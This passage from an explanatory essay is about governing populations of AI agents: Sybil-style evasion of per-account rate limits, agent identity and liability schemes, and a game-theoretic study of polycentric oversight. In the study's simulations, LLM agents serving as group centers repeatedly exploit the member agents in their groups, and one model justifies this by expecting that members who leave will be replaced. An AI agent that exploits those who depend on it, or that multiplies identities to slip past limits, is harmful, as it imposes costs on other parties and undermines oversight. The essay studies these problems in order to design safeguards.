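The five firms' own overseers could do more if everyone knew who owned each agent. Suppose the platform allows each account one search every ten seconds. A firm with 2,000 agents can open 4,000 accounts and keep searching at the same rate as before. Security researchers call this use of many identities by one party a Sybil attack. A limit on each owner would work better, but the platform has to know who the owners are. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person.

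Reid and colleagues propose that each agent have an identity traceable to an accountable owner, and that each firm cryptographically sign its agents' activity records. A signature makes it hard for the firm to deny later that it vouched for a record, though it doesn't prove the record is true. The operator could then tell each firm how much of the load came from its agents, and the firm could decide which searches to drop. This would be better than cutting every agent's searches equally, because the firm, unlike the operator, knows which trips are urgent.

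Parts of this system exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognize that an agent made a purchase. But the overload comes from agents that search, and most searches don't end in a purchase. Reid and colleagues point out that agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a service that gives websites free security certificates.

Identities are also hard to withdraw, because a registry can't reliably notify everyone who might check them. Current systems therefore issue identities that expire quickly. If identities lasted an hour, a banned firm's 2,000 agents could still make up to 1.44 million searches on platforms that hadn't been notified of the ban.

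Liability can't deter an agent, which has nothing to lose, but it can give the owner a reason to set limits. It is hard to apply to the overload because the platform would still have received 1,600 searches a second and failed without any one of the five firms, so each firm can argue that its own agents made no difference. The rules could divide the cost of the damage according to each firm's share of the searches. If the overload cost $100,000, each firm would pay $20,000. This requires records of how many searches each firm sent, and it works only for firms that have accepted the rules or that a court can identify.

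Charging a price can discourage harmful use before it does damage, without anyone having to be found at fault. At a tenth of a cent per fare option, the man who wanted one ticket would have paid about $880 for his search.

### Several centers

In polycentric governance, several independent authorities operate in the same area. An agent's owner might use one company's identity registry, another's payment network and a third's booking platform, and each company could refuse agents that break its rules. No single authority would have to be trustworthy, because owners could leave a bad one.

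*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when the threat of leaving works. An agent can work alone and lose 1 per round, or join a group that splits this loss equally. One agent, the center, makes the group's decisions, and every other member loses another 0.6 per round by giving up control. In a group of two, the member that isn't the center loses 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per round, so it would do better alone. In a group of three, each such member loses about 0.93, so joining is worthwhile.

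The center can also exploit a member, which transfers 0.4 per round from the member to the center. The member can't leave for five rounds. When it does leave a group of seven, the center's share of the cost rises from 1/7 to 1/6, or by about 0.024 per round. The game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round, so the center can expect to lose about 2.26. Five rounds of exploitation bring in only about 1.96, so the center has no reason to exploit the member. The expected loss falls to 1.70 in a group of eight and 0.11 in a group of 30, so the center gains from exploitation in both.

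More generally, the threat of leaving protects members of a group of size m if

m(m − 1) ≤ αδᴸκ / (d(1 − δᴸ)),

where κ is the shared cost, d is what the center can take from a member per round, δ is the chance that the game continues, L is the number of rounds before a member can leave, and α is the chance that an exploited member finds out and leaves. With the numbers above, the limit is seven. If members could leave after one round, it would rise to 16. If only half of exploited members left, it would fall to five. Thirty agents in groups of three to seven need at least five centers, so a single center for everyone can't be kept honest this way.

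Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had 30 agents running GPT-6 Luna play the game for 20 periods of five rounds each. They ran five pairs of simulations. In one simulation of each pair, a single agent began as the center for all the agents, and in the other, every agent began alone. They called a period polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members.

| Result | One center at first | All alone at first |
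|---|---|---|
| Polycentric periods | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Members' rounds under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Share of the gains from cooperation that centers took | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centers emerged in every run, but they didn't last. Groups grew to as many as 14 members, the centers exploited their members, the members left, and new groups formed. In the runs that began with one center, members ended up worse off overall than if they had all worked alone, which is why the centers' share exceeds 100%.

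Exploited members always left at the end of the period, but the certainty of losing them didn't deter the centers enough. The formula assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, whereas in the simulations others could join and former members could return. Given the same 1,988 decisions as Luna, the larger model GPT-6 Sol began new exploitation in 42%, compared with Luna's 32%. Where only Sol chose to exploit, most of its explanations were that new or returning members would replace those who left, while Luna's focused on the higher costs after members left. Five pairs of runs are too few for precise estimates, and departure is the game's only penalty for exploitation, so the results are weak evidence of how often real centers would exploit anyone.

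The more serious difficulty for the booking platform is that members can protect themselves from their center by leaving, but this doesn't help the outsiders harmed by the overload. A platform that suspends an aggressive travel firm loses that firm's fees to a more lenient competitor, so competition between centers could weaken the limits. Overlapping centers might prevent this, since a firm that changed platforms would still need its identity registry and payment network. The experiment can't test whether overlap helps, because each agent belonged to only one group at a time.

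Overlapping centers would also have to share their monitoring data. The payment network wouldn't detect the searches, and each platform could measure only its own load. If the overload moved from one platform to the next, the centers would need a way to slow the same agents everywhere at once. Stock exchange circuit breakers could serve as a model, but Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought the operators together to build one for agents. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt and interrupted other companies' business.
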